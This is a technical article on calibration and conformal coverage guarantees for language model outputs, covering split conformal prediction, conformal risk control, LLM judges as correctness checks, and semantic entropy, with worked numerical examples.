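# Calibration and coverage guarantees for open-ended language model outputs

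## Calibration and coverage for classifiers

Users can judge how far to trust a predictive model's output by the model's calibration and coverage. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Coverage applies to models that return a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. It measures how often the set contains a correct answer. Statisticians developed both ideas mainly for models with a limited range of outputs, such as a classifier that sorts photographs by the animal in them. Language models write free text instead, and their errors can read as fluently as their correct answers. The methods for applying calibration and coverage to free text are adapted from those for classifiers and inherit most of their limits.

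### Confidence calibration

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks whose last step, the softmax, turns raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that add up to one. The network outputs the label with the largest number, and engineers usually read that number as its confidence. Nothing in the arithmetic makes it a probability of being right. Write Ŷ for the label that the network picks, Y for the correct label and P̂ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

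P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. This probability describes how often the classifier is correct across all questions on which it outputs 0.8, since each individual answer is either right or wrong.

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. The analyst sorts a few thousand test predictions into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and calculates the share of correct predictions in each. The diagram has one bar per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. For a calibrated model, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal, while bars that fall below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small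 pictures in 100 categories. The bars of LeNet, an older network with five layers, lay close to the diagonal. A ResNet with 110 layers was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because, once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the training loss by increasing confidence.

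The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th bin, acc is its accuracy, conf is its average confidence and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

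The measured ECE depends on the bins, sometimes drastically. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) construct a model whose outputs are all very close to 0.5 but differ slightly between inputs, while the input fully determines the true outcome. The ECE is close to zero with two bins, but one half when computed without bins by conditioning on each exact output. They also prove that no method can certify a low unbinned ECE for a model with continuously varying outputs without assumptions about the data. A reported ECE is therefore best read as specific to the bins used.

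Engineers can repair poor calibration after training, using held-out examples with known answers. Binning groups predictions by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of held-out predictions in its bin that were correct. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, which softens or sharpens every confidence together. Guo and colleagues found that it was often the most effective method they tried on image and text classification. Binning, however, has a guarantee that holds for any model and any data distribution. With K bins and n independent held-out examples, its expected ECE is at most √(K/(2n)), or about 0.07 for ten bins and 1,000 examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that temperature scaling cannot have this kind of guarantee, because it maps different confidences to different values and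 so never pools enough examples at any one value.

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose two thirds of the questions put to a model are easy and one third are hard, and it answers 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.50 = 0.80. If it attaches a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its answers are correct, but the scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check. A model that outputs 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.50 on the hard ones has the same accuracy and is just as well calibrated, but its confidence shows which answers are more likely to be wrong. Any evaluation of calibration therefore also needs to measure how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

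### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration still gives the user a single answer with a confidence score. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s onwards, the user instead chooses a permitted error rate α, and the method returns a set of candidate answers large enough to contain the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, does not change the trained model and needs only a calibration set of n held-out examples with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure as follows.

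1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when answer y fits question x badly. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the softmax probability of label y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration questions, and sort these scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q̂, where the brackets mean rounding up.
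4. For a new question, return every label whose score is at most q̂.

With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold q̂ is the 18th smallest score. If the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.55, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.91, then q̂ = 0.72, and the prediction set includes every label whose softmax probability is at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the classifier gives a new picture 0.55 for "fox", 0.31 for "squirrel", 0.09 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the set is {fox, squirrel}. With 0.93 for "fox", it would be {fox}. If no label reaches 0.28, the set is empty and necessarily misses the true label, which counts toward the permitted error rate.

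The proof that such sets reach their target takes a few lines. The correct label of the new question is in the set exactly when its score, s_test, is at most q̂. Put s_test together with the n calibration scores and assume there are no ties. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lies at or below the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n+1). Setting k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ gives

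P(Y_test ∈ C(X_test)) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X_test) is the prediction set. In the example, 18 of the 20 positions count as a success, so coverage is exactly 90%. Had the threshold been the 17th score, coverage would have been 85%. Rounding up can overshoot the target by at most 1/(n+1). When the calibration set is too small for the formula to pick out a score, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label: at α = 0.1 this happens with eight calibration examples or fewer, and at α = 0.01 with 98 or fewer.

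Here, "of the same kind" means that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, so reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed bank, although those draws are not independent. The assumption fails if the calibration questions come from last year's users and the test questions from this year's. It also fails if engineers have tuned the model on the calibration questions, because the scores on those questions would then be lower than scores on new questions tend to be. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, call exchangeability unrealistic for many language tasks. One reason is that a language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the words within a text are not exchangeable. Whole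 questions with their answers can still be exchangeable, and most methods for open-ended answers apply the theorem at that level. For some changes in the data, weighted conformal prediction restores a guarantee by giving calibration examples unequal weight.

The proof uses no property of the model or the score, so the guarantee holds even with a bad score, but the sets get larger. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the method returns a random selection of labels large enough to reach the target, roughly nine labels in ten for 90% coverage. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of quality, and a comparison of methods has to look at how large the sets are and whether they grow on the questions that are actually difficult.

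The 1 − α guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new questions, but an engineer calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. For independent examples without ties, the long-run coverage of that threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, this is Beta(18, 2), which has mean 0.9 and standard deviation of about 0.065. Roughly one calibration set in twelve then produces a threshold whose true coverage is below 80%. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that number as a rule of thumb. Some methods account for this variation with a second tolerance, δ. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold has coverage of at least 1 − α.

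### Conformal risk control

Coverage treats every error alike, since the correct label is either in the set or not. In many tasks, some errors are worse than others. A system that lists the objects in a photograph may find four out of five, and a user may care about the share it missed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal argument from the probability of a miss to the expected value of a loss, such as the share of objects missed.

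Let λ be a threshold that makes the system more cautious as it rises, by enlarging its prediction sets or by making it decline more questions. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration example i at threshold λ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L_n(λ) the average over all n examples. The main condition is that the loss must not rise as λ rises. There must also be some setting, the most cautious one, at which the loss is no greater than α. The method then chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

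(n/(n+1)) · L_n(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new exchangeable example is at most α.

The term 1/(n+1) accounts for the worst possible loss on the unseen example. Suppose n = 99, α = 0.1, and each answer is either right (loss 0) or wrong (loss 1). With k errors among the calibration examples, the left-hand side is (k+1)/100, so the rule allows at most 9 errors. If the loss is 1 whenever the prediction set misses the correct label, the rule is identical to split conformal prediction. With 19 calibration examples it allows one error, which in the earlier example was the one whose score of 0.91 exceeded the threshold.

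The proof is also similar. Suppose the loss on the new example were known, and let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The actual rule assigns the new example the maximum possible loss, so it never picks a threshold below λ′. Because the loss cannot rise with λ, the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

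Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on, among other tasks, marking gut polyps in medical images, where the loss is the share of polyp pixels that the output leaves out. They set α = 0.1, calibrated on 1,000 images and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. For labelling the objects in photographs, with 4,000 calibration images, the average loss was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Both averages were just below the bound of 0.1, but with standard deviations of that size, many individual splits must have ended up slightly above it.

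The condition on the loss excludes some quantities that users may naturally want to limit, such as the share of wrong labels in a prediction set, which rises with each wrong label added and falls with each right one. For losses that can rise or fall as the set grows, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule may fail by an arbitrary amount, with the expected loss coming close to its maximum whatever α the user chose. This happens because, as in other statistical searches, one of many thresholds may look good on the calibration set by luck, and the rule will select it.

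They repair this by replacing the loss at λ with the largest loss at λ or any higher threshold. The modified loss never rises as λ increases, so the theorem applies, but the resulting threshold is needlessly cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a variant that applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each example. The variant produces a lower curve, but it compares that curve directly with α, without the correction for finite samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that monotone losses make the choice of threshold stable, meaning that one additional example does not change it in a harmful way. The second shows that stability is enough to control the risk. A rule that is stable for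 some other reason can therefore have a guarantee without a monotone loss.

### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both give marginal guarantees, which hold on average over all questions but may not hold for a particular kind of question. In the example above, two thirds of the questions are easy. Suppose α = 0.2 and the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. Coverage is then 80% overall, so the guarantee holds, but a specialist who asks only hard questions gets a set without the correct answer half of the time. Measuring overall coverage would not reveal this.

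A conditional guarantee holds within a stated group of questions, or given a stated event. For groups we can tell apart in advance, a simple way to get one is to calibrate each group separately. With 300 calibration questions, 200 easy and 100 hard, the threshold for the easy group is the 161st smallest of its 200 scores, and the threshold for the hard group is the 81st smallest of its 100. Both groups now have coverage of at least 80%. The sets for hard questions will be larger than before, and those for easy questions can shrink.

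Users of this method must choose the groups before looking at the calibration scores, and the system must be able to tell which group a new question belongs to. This is possible for groups based on topic, language or length, but usually not for groups based on difficulty. Each group also needs its own calibration examples, so dividing the data into many groups leaves few examples in each, and the thresholds then vary widely by chance. Within each group, coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

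Questions cannot usefully be divided until each has its own guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove this for inputs that never repeat exactly. Their argument takes any question x and any answer y, however absurd, and compares the real world with a second one that is identical except that each question has some tiny probability ε of being x, with y as its correct answer. A calibration set of n examples will almost always look the same in both worlds; the chance of a difference is at most nε. In the second world, a method with a guarantee for every single question must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1 − α. Because the calibration data are almost always the same, the method must include y with nearly the same probability in the real world, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Every absurd answer therefore belongs in the set with probability at least 1 − α, which makes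 the set worthless. Typed questions do sometimes recur word for word, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but most recur too rarely for calibration data to support a useful guarantee for each one.

### Obstacles in free text

Everything so far relies on a list of labels, which a language model does not have. The last step of split conformal prediction scores every possible answer and keeps those that score below the threshold. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces a model builds text from), there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, add that even if someone could score them all, the resulting sets would be too large to use. In practice, a system has to sample answers from the model and work with those. Conformal language modeling, for instance, calibrates a rule for when to stop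 sampling. Sampling adds a source of failure that classifiers do not have, because the correct answer may not be among the samples.

A language model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Even if the answer receives 90% of the probability in total, each string may receive only a few percent, so a string's probability is a poor measure of the model's confidence in its meaning. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) also observe in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that a response's likelihood becomes less indicative of its correctness as the response grows longer. Treating similar strings as equivalent isn't safe either, because a small difference in wording can change the meaning abruptly, as Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Language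 Modeling*.

The classifier setting also assumes one correct label Y per question. A model asked to name a European capital may reply "London" or "Paris", and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this example to argue that the two answers should count as equally good. Answers can also differ in how specific they are. Mohri and Hashimoto give the example of Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, where the full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, and "Kentucky" is correct but less specific. Longer texts mix true and false statements. In radiology report generation, one of the tasks of Quach and colleagues, a report may describe the size of the heart correctly but mention fluid in the lungs that is not there. Defining coverage for such a report requires deciding whether the whole text must be correct, each statement in it, or at least one text out of several.

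Each answer must then be judged correct or incorrect. For a classifier, a computer does this by comparing two labels, which leaves nothing to dispute. Free text needs a correctness check, which may be a rule that counts shared words, a human expert, or another language model instructed to grade. The conformal threshold is computed from the results of this check, so the guarantee always applies to those results rather than to true correctness. If prediction sets reach 90% coverage according to the check, but for 5% of questions it passes a set in which every answer is wrong, true coverage may be as low as 85%. Adding more calibration examples graded by the same check will not close that gap.

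## Deciding when two answers mean the same and when one is correct

Many methods for free text need both a correctness check and a way to group a model's sampled answers into semantic classes, which are sets of differently worded answers with the same meaning. Two correct answers can belong to different classes, as "London" and "Paris" do when the question asks for a European capital. Grouping needs no reference answer, so a system can do it for every new question. The correctness check usually compares an answer with a reference, so systems mostly run it on calibration and test questions, whose answers are known.

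### Grouping answers by meaning

One common method tests entailment in both directions. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and language models trained for this task can estimate whether one text entails another. If the question is when the Titanic sank, "15 April 1912" entails "in 1912", but "in 1912" does not entail "15 April 1912". Two answers go in the same class only if each entails the other, so these two go in different classes. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over meanings, uses classes built this way, as Azizi notes in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026). The method is slow because ten samples form 45 pairs and each pair needs two tests.

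A method that needs less computation uses an embedding model, or encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists, and two lists that nearly agree have a cosine similarity close to 1. Azizi groups answers greedily. The first answer starts a class, and every later answer whose similarity to it meets a threshold joins that class. The first answer left over starts the next class, and this repeats until every answer is in a class.

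Suppose a model gives the six answers below, in order, to the question about the Titanic. The ship hit the iceberg on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning, so answer 5 is wrong. The similarities are invented, and no two of answers 3, 4 and 6 have a similarity of 0.9 or more.

| Sampled answer | Similarity to answer 1 | Class at threshold 0.9 | Class at threshold 0.7 | Class by two-way entailment |
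|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "15 April 1912" | 1.00 | A | A | A |
| 2. "It sank on April 15, 1912." | 0.92 | A | A | A |
| 3. "April 1912" | 0.84 | B | A | B |
| 4. "In 1912" | 0.66 | C | B | C |
| 5. "14 April 1912" | 0.94 | A | A | D |
| 6. "The ship went under on the fifteenth of April, 1912." | 0.81 | D | A | A |

The strict threshold (0.9) produces four classes and the loose one (0.7) produces two. Semantic confidence, the share of answers in the largest class, is 50% with the strict threshold and 83% with the loose one, although the model and its answers are the same. Entailment also gives 50%, but its largest class has different members, because the strict threshold includes answer 5, which has the wrong date, and leaves out answer 6, which is right. No other threshold would fix this, because any value high enough to exclude answer 5 also excludes answers 2 and 6. The order of the answers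 also affects the result. If "In 1912" had come first, with a similarity of 0.85 to "April 1912" and less than 0.7 to the rest, the loose threshold would have grouped those two together, and the largest class would have held only 67% of the answers.

A third method extracts a short standard answer from each response instead of comparing responses with each other. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prompt a strong language model to do this, so that "It's Paris" becomes "Paris". They call this step a collapsing function, and the probability of a class is the total probability of all strings that the function maps to it. The prompt determines how fine the classes are. Extracting full dates puts the six answers above into the same four classes as under entailment, but extracting only years collapses all six into "1912", so the semantic confidence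 is 100%.

Neither result is a mistake in itself, since "In 1912" is a complete answer to a question about the year. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore include the question in the prompt when they ask a language model how similar two responses are. To reduce the number of calls, they also try prompting the model once per response, asking how many of the other responses match it.

### Checking an answer against a reference

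The simplest correctness check is exact match. For TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, Quach and colleagues accept an answer only if it matches one of the reference answers, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. This works when answers are a word or two long.

For longer texts, many researchers count shared words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1, precision is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29. Adding "I believe" lowers F1 to 0.22 without changing the meaning. Recall stays at 1, but it is also 1 for the wrong answer "It is not Paris".

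ROUGE-L is a similar score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Quach and colleagues accept a news summary if it scores at least 0.35 against human-written summaries, and a single sentence if it scores at least 0.4. They chose these cut-offs by inspecting examples. Changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning but lower its score only slightly. For example, "The company reported a loss of $3 million in March" scores 0.9 against the same sentence with "profit" in place of "loss".

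A check can also compare extracted facts. For chest X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues use CheXbert, a model that labels a report for 14 findings. They run it on both the generated report and the radiologist's, and the generated report passes only if all 14 labels agree. This check is strict, but it ignores whatever the labels leave out, such as which lung is affected.

Azizi accepts an answer if it passes any one of a series of tests. These include substring matching, a ROUGE-L score above 0.15 and, as a last resort, an embedding similarity above 0.4. One reference answer in the data consisted only of a flag emoji, which the clean-up step reduced to an empty string that matches every answer. This error affected only six of 10,520 labels.

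The choice of encoder mattered far more. Azizi kept the sampled answers and all thresholds fixed and changed only the encoder, which was used both to group answers and to match them against the reference. On TriviaQA, with answers from Qwen3-8B and a coverage target of 90%, measured coverage was 81.1% with the default encoder, 93.3% with a second and 100% with a third. The third encoder rated almost any two texts as similar, so every prediction set consisted of a single class and every class matched the reference. It would look like the best of the three by coverage and set size alone, even though matching against the reference no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

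### Strict and lenient errors

A coverage guarantee concerns only the answers that the correctness check accepts. What it implies about answers that are actually correct depends on whether the check makes strict errors, which reject correct answers, or lenient errors, which accept wrong ones.

Quach and colleagues prove that the coverage guarantee still holds when the check for correctness rejects some right answers, provided it never accepts a wrong one. Whenever such a check accepts something in the set, the set contains a right answer, so true coverage is at least as high as measured coverage. However, this strictness makes the sets larger or leaves no usable threshold at all. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) ran into this problem with *Conformal Language Modeling*'s strict rule for X-ray reports, because requiring exact agreement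 on the labels left too few acceptable reports to calibrate on. It therefore accepted any report with an F1 of at least 0.4 on the findings marked as present. If the radiologist lists five findings, a report that names two of them, misses three and adds two false ones has an F1 of 0.44 and passes. The study aimed for coverage of 55% and 70%, where coverage means only that the set contains a report that meets this F1 threshold.

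According to Quach and colleagues, the most reliable check is to ask users or several human annotators, but this is often expensive. Researchers now commonly use a language model as the judge. For example, in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the small model gpt-5-nano label individual claims as factual or not, and validated its labels against human ones.

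Two judges can agree with people about equally often but make different kinds of errors. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared judges with one human annotator on 200 free-text answers to questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini agreed with the annotator on 96.5% of them, with six strict errors and one lenient one. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 97.0%, with one strict error and five lenient ones. Claude Sonnet 5 is the riskier choice for a coverage guarantee because lenient errors count wrong answers as correct, although with so few errors the difference between the judges could partly be chance.

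GPT-5-mini was also strict on larger samples. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with human labels, it passed 0.46% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.5% of the right ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on only 40 claims and also found mostly strict errors. These figures may not carry over to other material. TruthfulQA supplies reference answers, but a judge that has to rely on its own knowledge may make the same factual errors as the model it grades.

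### Calibrating the check

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues treat the check's cut-off as one more threshold to calibrate. A score rates how well the model's answer agrees with the reference, and the answer passes if the score is at least β. People then grade n of the answers by hand. Let C be the number of answers that are truly wrong, L2 the number that the check marks as wrong, and L1 the number of wrong answers that it passes. Every wrong answer is either marked as wrong or passed, so

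C ≤ L1 + L2.

Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and the check flags 27 of them as wrong, along with five correct answers. Then L1 = 3, L2 = 32, and the bound is 35.

The two terms on the right need different amounts of human work. A computer can measure L2 on as many answers as there are references for, but measuring L1 requires human grading. However, L1 can only fall as β rises, because a stricter check passes fewer answers, so conformal risk control applies to it. Let γ be the permitted share of answers that are wrong but pass. The rule is to choose the smallest β for which

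(L1 + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ γ.

On new questions of the same kind, the true error rate is then, in expectation, at most the measured rate plus γ. (The formula printed in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* averages all answers marked as wrong, a quantity that rises with β. The guarantee needs L1 as the text defines it.)

The researchers graded 100 answers by hand from each of two datasets. On TriviaQA, recall with a cut-off of 0.5 made no mistakes, which gives γ = 1/101, or about one percentage point. On Temporal Sequences, which has many long answers, F1 made 45 mistakes and recall made 13. The researchers then had Gemini Pro, which had also generated the answers, rate the similarity of each answer to the reference from 1 to 10. With a cut-off of 7, it made four mistakes. Even if all four were wrong answers accepted as correct, γ is 5/101, so the measured error rate should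 be at most five percentage points too low.

The comparison favours the judge somewhat, because its cut-off was fitted to those 100 answers while F1 and recall kept their cut-offs from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the judge made two mistakes and recall made none. The bound of five points is also an average over possible samples of 100 answers. Four mistakes in one such sample are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

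For a system that gives single answers, the five points are added to α, so a limit of 10% becomes 15%. Lenient errors affect prediction sets more, because each additional answer could be wrongly accepted. Suppose the check passes 2% of wrong answers, independently of each other. If a model gives 20 wrong answers to a question, there is about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) that at least one passes, in which case the question counts as covered. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that accepts a false answer will probably accept its paraphrases, but the rate per answer still understates the rate per set.

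### Random noise and biased judges

In several recent experiments, conformal methods stayed within their risk limits despite wrong calibration labels, but they often answered far fewer questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) randomly flipped calibration labels for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With 10% of the labels flipped, the share of questions that the system answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, while the rate at which it exceeded its risk limit fell from 0.11 to zero. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates language models that judge which of two responses is better, kept the true error rate below its 10% limit with up to 20% of the labels flipped, but at 20% many configurations accepted almost nothing.

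If a share r of the accepted answers is wrong and a share η of the labels is flipped at random, the measured error rate is r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η. With r = 0.05 and η = 0.10, it is 14%, because there are far more right answers than wrong ones to mislabel. Calibration therefore overestimates the error rate and tightens the threshold. With 20% of the labels flipped, even a flawless system has a measured error rate of 20%, so it can meet a 10% limit only by luck.

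A lenient judge has the opposite effect. If 15% of the accepted answers are wrong and the judge marks half of those wrong answers as correct, the measured error rate is 7.5%, so the system appears to meet a 10% limit. Robustness to random flips is therefore not evidence of robustness to an imperfect judge.

Engineers can correct for a judge's bias if they know its error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. People grade a small sample, which provides estimates of the share of wrong answers that the judge flags (TPR) and the share of right answers that it flags (FPR). The test then compares the judge's results with an adjusted limit,

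α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

For the GPT-5-mini judge on TruthfulQA, TPR is 0.995 and FPR is 0.085, so a true failure rate of 10% corresponds to a measured rate of 17.6%. For a lenient judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01, the same true rate corresponds to a measured rate of 8.9%, so the limit on the measured rate has to be lower than α. A similar correction exists for prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows that the threshold for clean labels can be recovered from noisy labels alone if the noise level is known.

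That result assumes that, given the true label, the noise does not depend on the input. The adjusted limit also requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the graded sample as in use. Language model judges may well violate both conditions. The right answers that GPT-5-mini rejected on TruthfulQA were typically hedged or incompletely phrased, so its error rate depends on how a model words its answers. If engineers estimate the rates on blunt answers and then train the model to express doubt, the judge will probably reject more of its right answers, making the old correction inaccurate.

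## Semantic entropy as a measure of disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree after a system has grouped them by meaning. A model that gives the same answer ten times is more likely to be right than one that gives several different answers. Neither the grouping nor the measure requires reference answers or labelled examples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised the formula and tested it on newer models.

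### Calculation

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread over its outcomes. For semantic classes c with probabilities p(c), it is

SE = −Σ_c p(c) · log p(c).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually five to ten, at a temperature (a setting for how random the sampling is) high enough to let them vary.
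2. Group the answers into semantic classes.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each class.
4. Apply the formula to these totals.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the strings is still 0.94. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so they form one class with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.33.

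The simplest way to estimate p(c) is to count answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy, and it works even for models that return only text. If ten answers split into classes of 6, 3 and 1, the estimate is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give log 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

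The other version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 give 0.81, while eight give 0.43. Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens so that long answers don't look uncertain merely because they are long. This average corresponds to a probability of 0.9 in both cases. They acknowledge that this length normalization has little theoretical justification. They also divide each class's total by the sum over all classes, because the adjusted values no longer add up to one.

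If all ten answers in the 6–3–1 split have different wordings, and the adjusted probabilities are 0.8 for each of the six answers, 0.5 for each of the three and 0.3 for the last one, the class totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3. The classes have shares of 73%, 23% and 5%, and the entropy is 0.71 nats instead of 0.90. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, the two versions performed about equally well.

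In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used a different formula, which averaged −log p(c) over the classes they found. In the example with "Paris" at 0.9 and "London" at 0.1, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the rare answer counts as much as the common one. Entropy values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

Small samples can miss disagreement. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, but ten samples have a 35% chance of all agreeing, which gives an estimate of 0. With five samples, the chance is 59%. The estimate also depends on how the answers are grouped. Calculated from the number of answers in each group, the entropy of the six answers about the Titanic is 1.24 nats under two-way entailment, 0.45 with the loose similarity threshold, and 0 if the system extracts only the year.

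### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Researchers usually evaluate semantic entropy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that perfectly separates wrong answers from right ones has an AUROC of 1. Kuhn and colleagues chose this measure over a calibration measure because a language model assigns probabilities to strings, not meanings. They argue that checking the calibration of a meaning would require adding up the probabilities of every possible way to express the right answer.

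They tested OPT, a family of models with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Just counting the classes among ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's answers fell into 3.89 classes on average for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

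Farquhar and colleagues studied confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic. They left out supporting passages to make errors more common. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to calculate the entropy and one at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 compared with the reference answer.

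Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. The researchers compared it with three other methods:

- Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, reached 0.691.
- P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true, reached 0.698.
- Embedding regression, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations (hidden states) and labelled answers, reached 0.687.

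Embedding regression did worse still when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it involves no training.

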